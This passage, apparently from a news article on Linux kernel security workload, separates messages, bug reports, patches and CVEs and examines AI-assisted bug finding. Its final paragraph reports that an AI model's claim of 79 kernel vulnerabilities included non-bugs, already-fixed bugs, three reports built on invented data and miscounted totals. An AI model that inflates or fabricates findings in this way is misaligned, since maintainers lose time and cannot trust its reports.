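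A few months earlier, on about 1 September, Kroah-Hartman had similarly written that things didn't seem to be slowing down, even in old subsystems that should be stable. He had 4,807 messages to deal with, of which 1,732 were about USB and had arrived in the previous few weeks. The messages included both patches and discussion, so the total isn't a count of the bugs people had found.

### Reports, patches and CVEs

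Headlines about the surge in reports often treat four quantities as one. Since May, people outside the project have been able to track only two of them well.

| Quantity | Most recent figure | Known since May? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the security list | 5 to 10 a day, Tarreau's estimate from March | No new count |
| Public bug reports | None for the whole kernel | Only remarks about parts of it, such as BPF |
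| Patches | 19,671 commits in the 7.4 merge window | Yes, for accepted patches |
| CVEs | 9,787 for 2026, as of 30 November | Yes |

No one seems to have counted the patches that people post, as opposed to those that developers accept. The nearest substitute is the workload that Sashiko's developers want it to handle, at least 1,500 patches a day, but that includes new versions of earlier patches.

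The four quantities can also move in different directions. Suppose ten people use AI tools and find the same bug in a driver. Before May, they would have sent ten messages to the security list, resulting in one commit and one CVE. If they are all experienced and follow the November rules, they post ten patches and write privately to the driver's maintainers. The security list then receives nothing, but the result is still one commit and one CVE.

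A large number of reports may also lead to very few fixes. At Kernel Recipes, Kroah-Hartman discussed a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 79 vulnerabilities in the kernel. He obtained the data and found that the model had started from old fixes and looked for similar bugs elsewhere. Of the reports, 24 described only a crash, 14 weren't bugs, three relied on invented data, and 15 described bugs that developers had already fixed. That left 26 real bugs, six of them duplicates. These categories add up to 82, not 79, which he attributed to the models' poor arithmetic. Seven of the remaining 20 bugs needed a malicious disk image, which the threat model excludes. After he removed everything outside the threat model, ten fixes remained, about as many patches as the kernel accepts in an hour.
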